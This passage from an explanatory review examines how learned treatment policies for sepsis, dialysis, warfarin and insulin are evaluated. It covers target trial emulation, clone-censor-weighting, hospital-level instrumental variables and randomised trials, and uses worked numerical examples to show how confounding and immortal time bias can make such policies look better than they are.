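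A concordance analysis usually has trouble specifying treatment strategies that a trial could assign. Researchers could not assign an arriving patient to "treatment that turned out to agree with the policy", because agreement is known only after treatment. A trial would compare something like "keep the vasopressor within one dose level of the policy's recommendation until the patient leaves intensive care" with usual care. Researchers must then state how far the dose may depart from the recommendation and how long the policy applies, which a dose-gap curve leaves unspecified.

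Three examples from Hansford and colleagues show that getting the timing right can change a result completely. The figures are hazard ratios, except for the odds ratio of 0.23, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Question | Analysis with faulty timing | Emulation | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemotherapy treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64) | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28) | Compatible with the emulation |
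| Shorter rather than longer chemotherapy for colon cancer | 3.33 (1.04 to 10.65) | 0.96 (0.43 to 2.14) | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08) |
| Statins and cancer | 0.23 (0.20 to 0.26) for lung cancer | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) | No effect |

In all three, the faulty analysis favoured getting the treatment or staying on it, at least partly because patients had to remain alive or free of cancer long enough to do so. The trials' results were already known, so the emulations show that the method can reproduce a result, which is easier than predicting one.

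### A rule that starts at hour six

Emulation is harder when a strategy is carried out over time. Suppose a policy is to start a drug at hour six. At hour three, the records of a patient who will get the drug at hour six look the same as those of a patient who will never get it, so the analyst can't assign either patient to the right group at the start.

The clone-censor-weight method avoids this problem in three steps. The analyst assigns a copy, or clone, of each patient to every strategy. When the patient's actual treatment departs from a strategy, the analyst censors (stops following) the copy assigned to it. The analyst then gives the remaining copies extra weight to represent similar copies that were censored.

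Suppose again that there are 1,000 patients and that 100 die before hour six. Half of the 900 still alive are mildly ill, and 10 per cent of them later die. The other half are severely ill, and 30 per cent of them later die. The drug has no effect. Physicians start it at hour six in 20 per cent of the mildly ill patients and 80 per cent of the severely ill ones.

| | "Start at hour six" | "Never start" |
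|---|---|---|
| Copies entered at hour zero | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths before hour six | 100 | 100 |
| Copies censored at hour six | 450 | 450 |
| Copies remaining | 90 mild, 360 severe | 360 mild, 90 severe |
| Later deaths among them | 9 + 108 = 117 | 36 + 27 = 63 |
| Later deaths after weighting | 45 + 135 = 180 | 45 + 135 = 180 |
| Total mortality | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The 100 early deaths count under both strategies because those patients had not yet departed from either one when they died. Surviving to hour six therefore doesn't favor either strategy, so there is no immortal time bias. The weights adjust for severity by counting each remaining copy 5 times if its treatment was unusual for a patient that sick and 1.25 times if it was typical.

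If the charts didn't record severity, every remaining copy would get a weight of 2. Estimated mortality would then be 33 per cent with the drug and 23 per cent without it, even though the drug has no effect. Cloning fixes the timing, but the records must still contain whatever made physicians depart from the strategy. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) calls this assumption conditional exchangeability. Its diagrams show that the assumption also depends on the order of treatment and outcome within each time interval, and that analysts may have to shift the treatment labels by one interval to restore it.

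The method also needs overlap. When a learned policy makes hourly decisions, few patients have treatment that matches it throughout (at most 8 per cent in the vasopressin study), and only their copies remain uncensored to the end. Researchers can keep more copies by allowing a grace period, for example letting physicians start the drug up to three hours after the recommendation. They then evaluate a looser policy, although it may be closer to what a busy unit would do.

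### Eighty-one rules for starting dialysis

Morzywołek, Steen and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Timing of dialysis in acute kidney injury using routinely collected data* to compare 81 rules for starting dialysis in intensive care. Dialysis can save the life of a patient whose kidneys have suddenly failed, but it can also cause bleeding, infection and low blood pressure, and many patients recover without it. Each rule started dialysis when the blood's potassium rose above a threshold (6.0, 6.5 or 7.0 mEq/l), when its pH fell below a threshold (7.2, 7.1 or 7.0), or when the patient had passed very little urine for 24 hours. The rules set both thresholds separately for patients who were already passing little urine and those who were not, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

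The team followed 5,622 patients at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, so the analysis began with about 455,000 copies. The best rule's thresholds for starting dialysis were a potassium level of 7.0, and a pH below 7.2 in patients passing little urine or below 7.0 in the others. Under this rule, estimated 30-day mortality in intensive care was 10.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 11.7), compared with 12.7 per cent under usual care. About as many patients would start dialysis under the rule (475) as under usual care (471).

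The team used the data to choose the best rule, so this analysis comes close to evaluating a learned policy and carries the same risk that the chosen rule did well by chance. To check for this, the team repeatedly chose the best rule on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest. Mortality in these tests was 10.7 per cent, so chance explains little of the result. Like any test on held-out patients, this check can't detect confounding.

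The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. A reduction of 2.2 percentage points among 5,622 patients is about 124 lives. The rule can only change survival for patients whose dialysis it adds, removes or reschedules, and there are at most 946 of them (471 + 475, if the groups don't overlap). It would have to save at least 13 of every 100 patients it affects. Even the low end of the team's interval, 1.3 points, implies about 8 in 100. Morzywołek and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials that found no evidence of better survival with early dialysis. Those trials tested different thresholds, but unrecorded differences in severity seem a likelier source of much of the gain. If physicians start dialysis early in patients who are declining in ways the chart misses, those patients' copies drop out of the "wait" rules, and the copies that remain belong to healthier patients.

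For comparison, *Timing of dialysis initiation to reduce mortality and cardiovascular events* (2021) emulated a randomised trial of early and late dialysis in chronic kidney disease and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 (0.94 to 0.99), in line with the trial. The effect of timing was small, although chronic disease is a different problem.

Morzywołek and colleagues describe their analysis as hypothesis generating and want a trial in several hospitals to test the rule.

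### Ventilators, feeding and albumin

Some emulations find no survival benefit. Reep, Wils and colleagues (2026), in *Switching from controlled to assisted ventilation based on oxygenation thresholds and PEEP*, compared nine rules for when a ventilator should stop doing all the work of breathing and start assisting the patient's own breaths. The rules used the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen supplied, and some also used the ventilator's pressure setting. Among 1,635 patients in the Boston records, waiting for a ratio of 250 instead of 150 delayed successful removal of the breathing tube by 2.3 days (0.8 to 4.2), but mortality didn't differ between the rules. The team adjusted for ten measurements that changed over time, including sedation and blood pH, and had to assume that these covered everything relevant.

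A target trial emulation can use cloning, censoring and weighting and still start follow-up at the wrong time. *Early versus delayed enteral nutrition in septic shock* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,003 patients who developed septic shock within 96 hours of entering intensive care, but started follow-up at admission. No trial could enrol patients that way, because nobody knows at admission who will develop shock later. A patient whose shock began at hour 60 had to survive until then to be included, and might already have been fed. The study also required a stay of at least 24 hours, which can't be known at admission either.

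Estimated 28-day mortality was 30.0 per cent with tube feeding in the first 48 hours and 35.0 per cent with feeding between 48 and 96 hours. The survival curves separated soon after admission, which is odd because physicians had started feeding only 14 per cent of the patients by hour 48. The two strategies had barely diverged by then, so most of any real benefit should appear later. The weights used changes in lactate and norepinephrine but, as in *DeepEN*, apparently not vomiting or a swollen abdomen. Starting follow-up at the onset of shock would solve the problem of early separation but not that of the missing variables.

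The same analysis can also produce opposite results at different hospitals. *Oxygenation thresholds for invasive ventilation in hypoxemic respiratory failure* (Yarnell, Angriman and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for how low a patient's oxygen should fall before physicians put in a breathing tube. It used G-computation, which models how patients' conditions change and then simulates each rule. Among 3,357 patients in Boston, predicted mortality was lowest with the earliest threshold, at 22.2 per cent, and 3.5 percentage points higher with the latest. Among 1,279 patients in Amsterdam, it was highest with the earliest threshold, at 14.6 per cent, and 1.9 points lower with the latest.

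Yarnell and colleagues plausibly suggest that the effect depends on patients' baseline risk and the clinical setting. But the Amsterdam records also lacked data on other illnesses and on breathing effort, which physicians consider when deciding whether to intubate. Poorer adjustment could therefore explain some of the reversal. A learned policy that favoured early intubation would look beneficial in one city and harmful in the other.

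Measuring and adjusting for more confounders can bring an emulation's estimate closer to trial results. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* used the Boston records to estimate whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to intravenous fluid reduces deaths from sepsis. Allowing too long a window for treatment to start introduced immortal time bias. As the researchers added confounders chosen with expert knowledge, the estimate approached the randomised result. Without a trial for comparison, they could not have known when they had included enough confounders.

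### Comparing hospitals instead of patients

Researchers compare hospitals to try to account for causes that nobody recorded. Suppose two hospitals each admit 500 patients who look well at the bedside and 500 who look ill, and the charts don't show which is which. As before, 10 per cent of the well-looking patients and 40 per cent of the ill-looking ones die, whatever the treatment. Hospital A gives the treatment a policy recommends to 90 per cent of the well-looking patients and 50 per cent of the ill-looking ones, while hospital B gives it to 60 and 20 per cent.

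| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Died with the recommended treatment | 145 of 700 (21%) | 70 of 400 (18%) |
| Died with another treatment | 105 of 300 (35%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Died in total | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Within each hospital the recommended treatment appears to save lives. Between hospitals the benefit disappears, because hospital A used the treatment far more often and lost just as many patients. To estimate the treatment's effect, the analyst divides the difference in mortality by the difference in how often the hospitals used it:

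effect = (25% − 25%) / (70% − 40%) = 0.

Here the hospital serves as an instrument, something that changes which treatment patients get without otherwise affecting their outcome. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, a study of cancer teams, gives the three main assumptions: the instrument must be associated with the treatment, influence the outcome only through the treatment, and share no cause with the outcome. Researchers can check the first by counting treatments at each hospital, but they have to argue for the other two.

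A physician's preference can also serve as an instrument, and *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains that researchers usually infer it from earlier prescriptions. *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity* reports that the ESORT study of emergency surgery similarly measured each hospital's tendency to operate by the share of eligible patients who had surgery in the previous 12 months. Using earlier patients keeps the current patient's condition out of the measure.

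The pneumonia study *Mortality after broad‐ versus narrow‐spectrum antibiotic treatment* used hospitals' antibiotic preferences nationwide to compare the two treatments. A hospital's preference strongly predicted which antibiotics its patients received, but estimated 30-day mortality was 10.0 per cent with either type (difference 0.0 points, −0.7 to 0.8). A statistical test suggested that hidden differences between patients would have distorted an ordinary comparison.

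#### When the better hospital also agrees more

Suppose hospital A also gives antibiotics sooner, and this alone lowers its mortality to 22 per cent. The calculation becomes (22 − 25) / (70 − 40), and the worthless policy appears to save 10 of every 100 patients treated according to it. Dividing by the difference in agreement turns a 3-point gap in mortality into an apparent benefit of 10 points, which would have been 30 points if the hospitals' agreement rates had been only 10 points apart. The method therefore works best when hospitals differ greatly in the treatment of interest and very little in anything else.

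Such combinations are likely, because a unit that prefers one treatment often has views about related ones. Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental variable analysis to estimate treatment effects*, describe such a combination as a common cause of the instrument and the outcome. Their simulations showed potential benefits from also adjusting for the hospital. This adjustment can help with differences that affect everyone in a hospital, but within a hospital, a careful physician may still combine good dosing with other good habits.

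Another weakness of using agreement with a learned policy as an instrument is that agreement depends on the patients. Physicians tend to match these policies more often when patients are stable, so a hospital with milder cases will have higher agreement even if its physicians make the same choices for similar patients as physicians elsewhere. The cancer study raises a similar concern, that treatment preferences reconstructed from routine records partly reflect the patients each centre sees.

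### The warfarin study

Researchers have compared centres in this way for a learned policy that doses warfarin, which is used to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. Too little warfarin can allow clots and too much can cause bleeding, so clinicians regularly measure how the blood clots with a test called the INR and adjust the dose to keep the INR between 2 and 3. The share of time a patient's INR is in that range is called the time in therapeutic range.

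The group's earlier paper, *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022), chose between versions of the policy with a patient-level concordance measure, which estimated each version's time in range from the patients whose doses agreed most closely with it. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) instead made the final comparison at the level of the treatment centre. They trained a policy on 22,502 warfarin patients from three randomised trials of newer drugs, rewarding it for each day in range. They tested it on 5,730 warfarin patients from a fourth trial, RE-LY, who attended 903 centres in 44 countries.

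For each centre, they calculated how closely clinicians' doses followed the policy. They related this to time in range and to a combined outcome of stroke, a clot elsewhere in the body or major bleeding, adjusting for patient, centre and country characteristics. They did the same for a simple rule that changes the dose by 10 or 15 per cent when the INR crosses fixed thresholds.

| For each 10-point rise in a centre's agreement | Learned policy | Simple rule |
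|---|---|---|
| Change in time in range | +6.78 points (6.29 to 7.28) | +6.10 points (5.67 to 6.54) |
| Hazard ratio for stroke, clot or major bleeding | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) |

The abstract gives the first upper limit as 1.00, but the reported p-value of 0.015 fits 0.98. Petch and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy improved little on the simple rule. A second version that also used age, ethnicity and other medicines did slightly worse than the first, which used only doses and INR results.

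Warfarin dosing has advantages over sepsis here, because the trials recorded the information that clinicians normally use to choose a dose, and each INR result gives quick feedback on the previous dose. But comparing centres instead of patients doesn't fully remove the influence of individual patients, because the study measured agreement and time in range in the same people. When a patient's INR is in range, the simple rule leaves the dose unchanged, and clinicians presumably do too. Suppose clinicians everywhere match the rule at 90 per cent of visits when the INR is in range and 50 per cent when it isn't. A centre whose patients are in range half the time will have 70 per cent agreement, and one whose patients are in range 70 per cent of the time will have 78 per cent. An 8-point difference in agreement would then accompany a 20-point difference in time in range, a steeper slope than the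 study found, even though clinicians at both centres dose in the same way.

A policy of never changing the dose would be a good test of this, because it should agree most with dosing decisions at centres whose patients are already stable. Petch and colleagues built such a policy and a random one, but they report no results for either in the main text.

Petch and colleagues did test whether centres with higher agreement simply gave better care overall. RE-LY had randomly assigned other patients at the same centres to dabigatran, which doesn't need INR-guided dosing. If general quality of care explained the result, those patients should also have had fewer events at centres with high agreement. Cardiovascular Business' *Struggling with warfarin?* quotes a commentator who applied the same reasoning to an earlier warfarin study in RE-LY. Among 9,467 dabigatran patients, the hazard ratio per 10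 points of agreement was 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02), which Petch and colleagues interpret as no association.

This is a much better negative control than the vasopressin study's test of odd and even hours, but its result is not decisive. The warfarin and dabigatran estimates point in the same direction, and their ratio is about 0.93, with an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.04 if the estimates are independent. The data therefore don't clearly show that agreement mattered more for warfarin patients. The control also can't detect differences between centres that affect only patients on warfarin. A centre that doses well may also test the INR more often or teach patients which foods interfere with the drug, and its patients may have been easier to keep in range from the start. Petch and colleagues call for a randomised trial before clinicians use the model routinely.

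## Randomised trials and prospective tests

A randomised trial can test a learned policy even if the policy was developed after the trial. If a coin toss decided each patient's treatment, it also decided whether that treatment agreed with the policy, so agreement can't reflect signs of illness that only the physician saw. Researchers can also randomise the advice, by showing a policy's recommendations to the physicians of some patients and not others.

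### Agreement by coin toss

Suppose a trial randomly assigned 2,000 sepsis patients to more fluid or early vasopressors. Researchers later apply a policy learned from other patients to the chart data recorded before randomisation. The policy recommends fluid for 1,000 patients, mostly milder cases, and vasopressors for the rest.

| Policy's recommendation | Died after fluid | Died after vasopressors |
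|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 50 of 500 (10%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Vasopressors | 150 of 500 (30%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
| All patients | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

Half of the patients in each row got the recommended treatment by chance, and 180 of those 1,000 patients died (50 + 130). Mortality under the policy would therefore be about 18 per cent. This is the raw concordance figure, E[Y | A = π(S)], but here it also estimates E[Y^π], because the patients whose treatment matched the policy have the same mix of severity as everyone else.

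Among the 1,000 patients whose treatment disagreed with the policy, 210 died (21 per cent). The 3-point gap still overstates what a hospital would gain from adopting the policy, because 21 per cent is the mortality expected if every patient received the opposite of what the policy advised. Giving everyone early vasopressors would result in 19 per cent mortality, so following the policy instead would save one more patient in 100.

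If a trial assigns two thirds of patients to vasopressors, the analyst needs inverse probability weights, as with ordinary patient records. But the researchers set the assignment probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them.

Such a reanalysis needs many patients, and a trial large enough to compare two treatments can easily be too small to test a rule for choosing between them. The policy and "vasopressors for everyone" differ only for the 1,000 patients in the top row, so the estimated gain depends on the difference between 50 deaths and 60. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.9 points worse to 2.9 points better.

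Most trials also randomise each patient only once, so they can test only a rule for that one decision. Even if a trial randomised patients between two doses with equal probability at every step, almost no patient would match a policy like the AI Clinician's throughout a typical stay.

Researchers have reanalysed ARISE and ProCESS, two older trials of a protocol for early sepsis treatment, in this way. They trained models on patients from some of the hospitals and tested them on patients from the others. The protocol appeared to help the patients with the largest predicted benefit, and it may have harmed those with the smallest. This is better evidence for individualised treatment than a dose-gap curve, but the choice was between two fixed strategies soon after arrival, which is much simpler than adjusting doses for days.

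### A fluid rule from ordinary records

*The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a rule for the same kind of single choice, whether to give a sepsis patient more or less fluid. Trials had found no average difference between the two strategies, so the team set out to predict which would suit each patient. They used records of 8,039 emergency department visits at two academic hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Physicians had chosen the fluids, so this was not a reanalysis of a randomised trial.

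One model predicted each patient's risk of death if they received less than two litres of fluid in the first six hours after diagnosis, and another predicted it if they received two litres or more. The rule recommended the volume with the lower predicted risk. Of the 1,608 patients held back for testing, 53 per cent had received the recommended volume. Of these, 5.5 per cent died in hospital, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. The team also used the models to estimate that mortality would fall from 7.1 to 4.3 per cent if everyone received the recommended volume, a reduction of 2.9 points when calculated from unrounded figures (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 4).

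The estimated death rate of 4.3 per cent is lower than the 5.5 per cent among patients who got the recommended volume. If 5.5 per cent is right for them, mortality among the rest would have to fall from 9.1 to about 3 per cent for the average to be 4.3. A different volume of fluid in the first six hours would then have prevented two thirds of their deaths, which is hard to believe.

Part of the explanation may be that the rule always picks the lower of two predictions. Suppose fluid volume made no difference and each prediction had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lower prediction would then be 2.8 points too low on average, about the size of the whole estimated benefit. Real errors are probably smaller for low-risk patients, and the two models may share some of them, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Confounding could explain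 the rest. The adjustment covered demographics, other illnesses, laboratory results and vital signs, but not physicians' other reasons for giving or withholding the second litre.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Two large trials have tested the strategy that the AI Clinician tended to recommend, which was less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians usually gave. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reported the CLOVERS trial, run at 60 American centres. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reported ARISE FLUIDS, run at 51 sites in three countries. Both trials enrolled patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. They randomly assigned these patients either to vasopressors, with further fluid only for specified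 reasons, or to more fluid before vasopressors.

| Less fluid compared with more fluid | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,563 | 963 |
| Median fluid over the next 24 hours | 1,267 and 3,400 mL | 1,140 and 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor in that time | 59% and 37% | 86.5% and 67.6% |
| Main outcome at 90 days | 14.0% and 14.9% died before going home | Median of 76 and 76 days alive and out of hospital |
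| Difference (95% interval) | −0.9 points (−4.4 to 2.6) | 0.0 days (−2.7 to 2.7) |

CLOVERS was designed to detect a difference of 4.5 points with 2,320 patients, but its monitoring board recommended stopping early because the groups were doing equally well. It still provides better evidence on survival than ARISE FLUIDS, in which Peake and colleagues counted a death as zero days out of hospital and compared medians. A median depends on the patient in the middle, so it can hide a modest change in deaths. Peake and colleagues found fluid in the lungs more often with the fluid strategy (5.0 per cent against 0.6 per cent). However, physicians knew which treatment each patient was getting, so they may have looked harder for that complication in patients who had received a lot of fluid.

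An individualised rule can still beat both strategies when neither is better on average. Suppose that half the patients in CLOVERS do better with one strategy and half with the other, and that a policy always picks the right one. For the policy to halve mortality from about 14.5 per cent, as the AI Clinician's most cautious estimate implied, mortality would have to be about 7 per cent with the right strategy and 22 per cent with the wrong one. The wrong early choice about fluid would then triple a patient's risk of death. For the policy to lower mortality by 3 percentage points, the two rates would have to be 11.5 and 17.5 per cent, which is more plausible but still a large effect.

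The subgroup results in CLOVERS don't settle whether such differences exist. Among patients with chronic heart failure, who tolerate fluid poorly, the difference was 3.4 points in favour of less fluid, with an interval from 15.3 points in favour of less to 8.5 in favour of more. Among patients with pneumonia, it was 2.2 points in favour of more fluid, with an interval from 5.6 points in favour of less to 9.9 in favour of more. The largest difference, 20 points in favour of less fluid, was among 73 patients on long-term dialysis, and its interval also included no effect. With so many subgroups, one large difference could easily be due to chance.

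The trials also tested something narrower than the AI Clinician's policy. Over 90 per cent of the CLOVERS patients were still in the emergency department at randomisation, with an average SOFA score of 3.4, and the assigned treatment lasted only 24 hours. The AI Clinician's advice covers patients already in intensive care, who are often sicker, and it may change every four hours. A policy could do well in intensive care without contradicting either trial. But if its developers attributed that success to less fluid and more vasopressor, they would need to explain why this would help later when it didn't help at the start.

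CLOVERS also shows that treatment can affect who enters intensive care, which is a problem for policies learned from intensive care records. Within a day, 525 patients assigned to less fluid and earlier vasopressors had entered intensive care, compared with 462 assigned to more fluid, probably because many hospitals prefer to give vasopressors there. If 100 patients in each group died after entering intensive care, mortality among those admitted would be 19 per cent with early vasopressors and 22 per cent with more fluid, although neither strategy had saved more lives. An analyst with only the intensive care records couldn't tell that early vasopressors had led to the admission of extra, milder cases.

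### Trials of vasopressin

VASST (2008) and VANISH (2016) compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in septic shock. Critical Care Reviews describes VASST as a double-blind trial in 27 centres. Patients already on vasopressors received either low-dose vasopressin or norepinephrine as the study drug. In the vasopressin group, 35.4 per cent of patients died within 28 days, compared with 39.3 per cent in the norepinephrine group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 10.7 percentage points in favour of vasopressin to 2.9 points against it.

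In VASST, patients who started on lower doses of norepinephrine did better with vasopressin (26.5 per cent died, against 35.7 per cent without it), while those on higher doses did not. This would fit OVISS, whose rule starts vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than physicians do. However, the difference in vasopressin's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant, and VANISH didn't confirm it. In VANISH, patients received either vasopressin or norepinephrine early, and 30.9 per cent of the vasopressin group died, against 27.5 per cent of the norepinephrine group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.4 points in favour of vasopressin to 12.3 against. Fewer patients on vasopressin needed kidney replacement therapy (25 against 35 per cent), which gives some support to OVISS's kidney result, though the effect in the trial was smaller.

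The Bottom Line gives the usual reply to such trials, which is that a more individual approach might show a benefit that a standard one does not, because vasopressin's effects depend on the dose, on how depleted the patient's own supply of the hormone is and on what other drugs are acting. This is a fair point, but it helps OVISS less than it would help a more selective rule. The OVISS rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, which is close to giving it early to nearly everyone, so trials of standard strategies are more relevant to it.

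If the study's odds ratio of 0.81 meant five fewer deaths per 100 patients, that would be almost six fewer per 100 patients who got vasopressin, which is slightly outside the VANISH interval. The comparison is rough because VANISH used vasopressin instead of norepinephrine, while the rule adds vasopressin to norepinephrine. Still, a benefit that large would be surprising after these trials, though a smaller one would not be.

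Two trials may provide better evidence on when to add vasopressin. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a study that randomises clusters of patients, with each cluster switching between a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug. Comparing each hospital with itself removes lasting differences in the quality of care, which weakened the comparisons between centres in the warfarin study. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a trial at the Cleveland Clinic that uses computer prompts to compare early with standard timing.

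These trials test earlier vasopressin, not the OVISS model. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it without machine learning, and the model would be worth using only if it did better. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in clinical settings before expanding nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, but no randomised trial of it appears to have started.

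Another registered sepsis trial does use a learned recommendation. According to IVTEAM, an algorithm uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure to identify patients who may survive more often with balanced crystalloids, a type of intravenous fluid, than with ordinary saline. The trial will enrol only these patients, so it can show whether balanced crystalloids are better for them, but not whether the algorithm chose the right patients, since others might benefit just as much.

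### Running a policy silently

Before physicians see a policy's advice, researchers can run the software on live patient data and hide its recommendations from the treating team. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes plans to run the AI Clinician this way in two NHS trusts, which the developers call "shadow mode". Off-duty intensive care physicians later looked at batches of patient data with the names removed, which let the developers check the policy's safety on current British patients.

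Silent running can reveal practical failures. A research database may list a laboratory result at 8:00 even though it didn't reach the ward until 9:30, so a policy that looked good on past records could be missing many of its inputs at the bedside. Researchers can also count how often the policy recommends a dose that no physician would accept and how often it disagrees with current practice, since a trial would have little to test if they rarely differed.

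Recording the software's recommendation before anyone knows what will happen to the patient removes some of the biases in a concordance analysis. Later measurements can't leak into the recommendation, and the developers can't pick the best of 500 policies after seeing who died. But confounding by severity remains, because physicians still choose the treatment.

The next step, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Senior doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study excludes patients who are not for full treatment, a limit that the large databases often don't record. It has no control group, and its listed outcomes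 are the system's reliability and the doctors' reactions, not survival. MedPath describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial.

That trial doesn't seem close. A registry copy of *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned completion date of June 2023, but the record was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. This is typical, as *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

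### Insulin dosing at the bedside

Researchers have made more progress with insulin, where the effect of a dose can be measured in the blood within hours. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) learned a dosing policy from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Their evidence included a dose-gap analysis much like the sepsis ones. Blood sugar control was best in patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations and worsened as the gap widened.

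Physicians then used the policy to treat 16 patients for five days and were free to overrule it. They adopted 90 per cent of its recommendations. The share of time that patients' blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61.4 per cent in the first 24 hours to 85.5 per cent in the last 24. But every patient received the policy's advice, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the advice caused. People with poorly controlled diabetes tend to improve in hospital anyway, because they get regular meals and daily insulin adjustments.

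Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, made the missing comparison, though for a different system, iNCDSS. They randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from the system, which physicians reviewed each morning, or to doses set by senior specialists. Over five days, patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the specialist group. The difference was 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0), so the system met the team's preset standard of being no more than 6 points worse.

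The specialists' patients did well without any algorithm. Their figure of 73.6 per cent is about halfway between the first-day and last-day figures in the 16-patient study, so ordinary specialist care might have produced much of the improvement in that study.

In Ying and colleagues' trial, physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial comes close to testing the algorithm itself. It shows that the algorithm can match experienced specialists for five days in fairly stable patients. The researchers excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and measured blood sugar, not survival. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) likewise found that physicians who used a learned system to dose insulin before meals did no worse than physicians giving the best usual care.

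These results may not apply to other systems. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, "AI-assisted" systems range from decision support to pumps that adjust themselves. But these results do show that a trial of a learned dosing system is feasible when the outcome is quick and easy to measure.

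### When physicians can see the advice

Physicians in a concordance analysis choose treatments without seeing the policy's advice. When they can see it, they decide when to follow it, and often follow only part of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they used the AI Clinician's recommendations on real patient cases. Some ignored the advice throughout, some relied on at least part of it in every decision, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, for example by following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the system but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

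*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured whether physicians adapt advice well. On past records, the system's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the physicians' overall. In cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, which are those where physicians would most want help, it was 1.43 points lower, although that shortfall could be due to chance.

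The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases, for which five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the advised physicians had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best options only 31.8 per cent of the time.

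After seeing the recommended treatment, physicians chose exactly that treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, up from 8.0 per cent. The increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or poor. But when it was poor, physicians were also more inclined to choose a neighbouring treatment, one step away in fluid or vasopressor dose, and these choices were much more likely to be good than choices further away.

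If physicians used a poor recommendation as a starting point and corrected it, the best decisions would still cluster near the recommended dose. A dose-gap curve drawn from these advised decisions would then wrongly attribute the benefit of those corrections to the policy.

To be useful, a policy must also sometimes disagree with clinicians. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, points out that a system meant to improve on current care will recommend things clinicians would not have done, often without explaining why. Clinicians then have to use what they know about the patient to judge whether the recommendation is better or dangerous, so whether they follow it is again linked to the patient's condition.

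#### Followers and non-followers in a trial

This link matters even when the advice is randomised. Suppose that, in a trial, the physicians of 1,000 patients see a policy's advice and the physicians of another 1,000 do not. In each group, half the patients look well and half look ill. Whatever the dose, 10 per cent of those who look well die, as do 40 per cent of those who look ill. Physicians who see the advice follow it for 80 per cent of the patients who look well and 40 per cent of those who look ill.

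| Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Advice shown and followed | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Advice shown but not followed | 130 of 400 (32.5%) |
| Advice shown, all patients | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Advice hidden, all patients | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Comparing the two whole groups shows that the advice has no effect. Comparing patients whose physicians followed the advice with those whose physicians did not brings back the original confounding, much as in the Coronary Drug Project. Comparing the patients whose physicians followed it with the whole hidden-advice group, 20 per cent against 25 per cent, is also confounded, although it may look like a randomised comparison.

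Comparing all patients by the group they were randomised to measures the effect of showing physicians the policy's advice, including when they ignore or improve on it. This is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the system than the effect of following the advice, which developers usually ask about. The two effects can differ because physicians may ignore a good policy they don't trust, in which case showing its advice could have no effect. Even a poor policy could help if it makes them reconsider their decisions.

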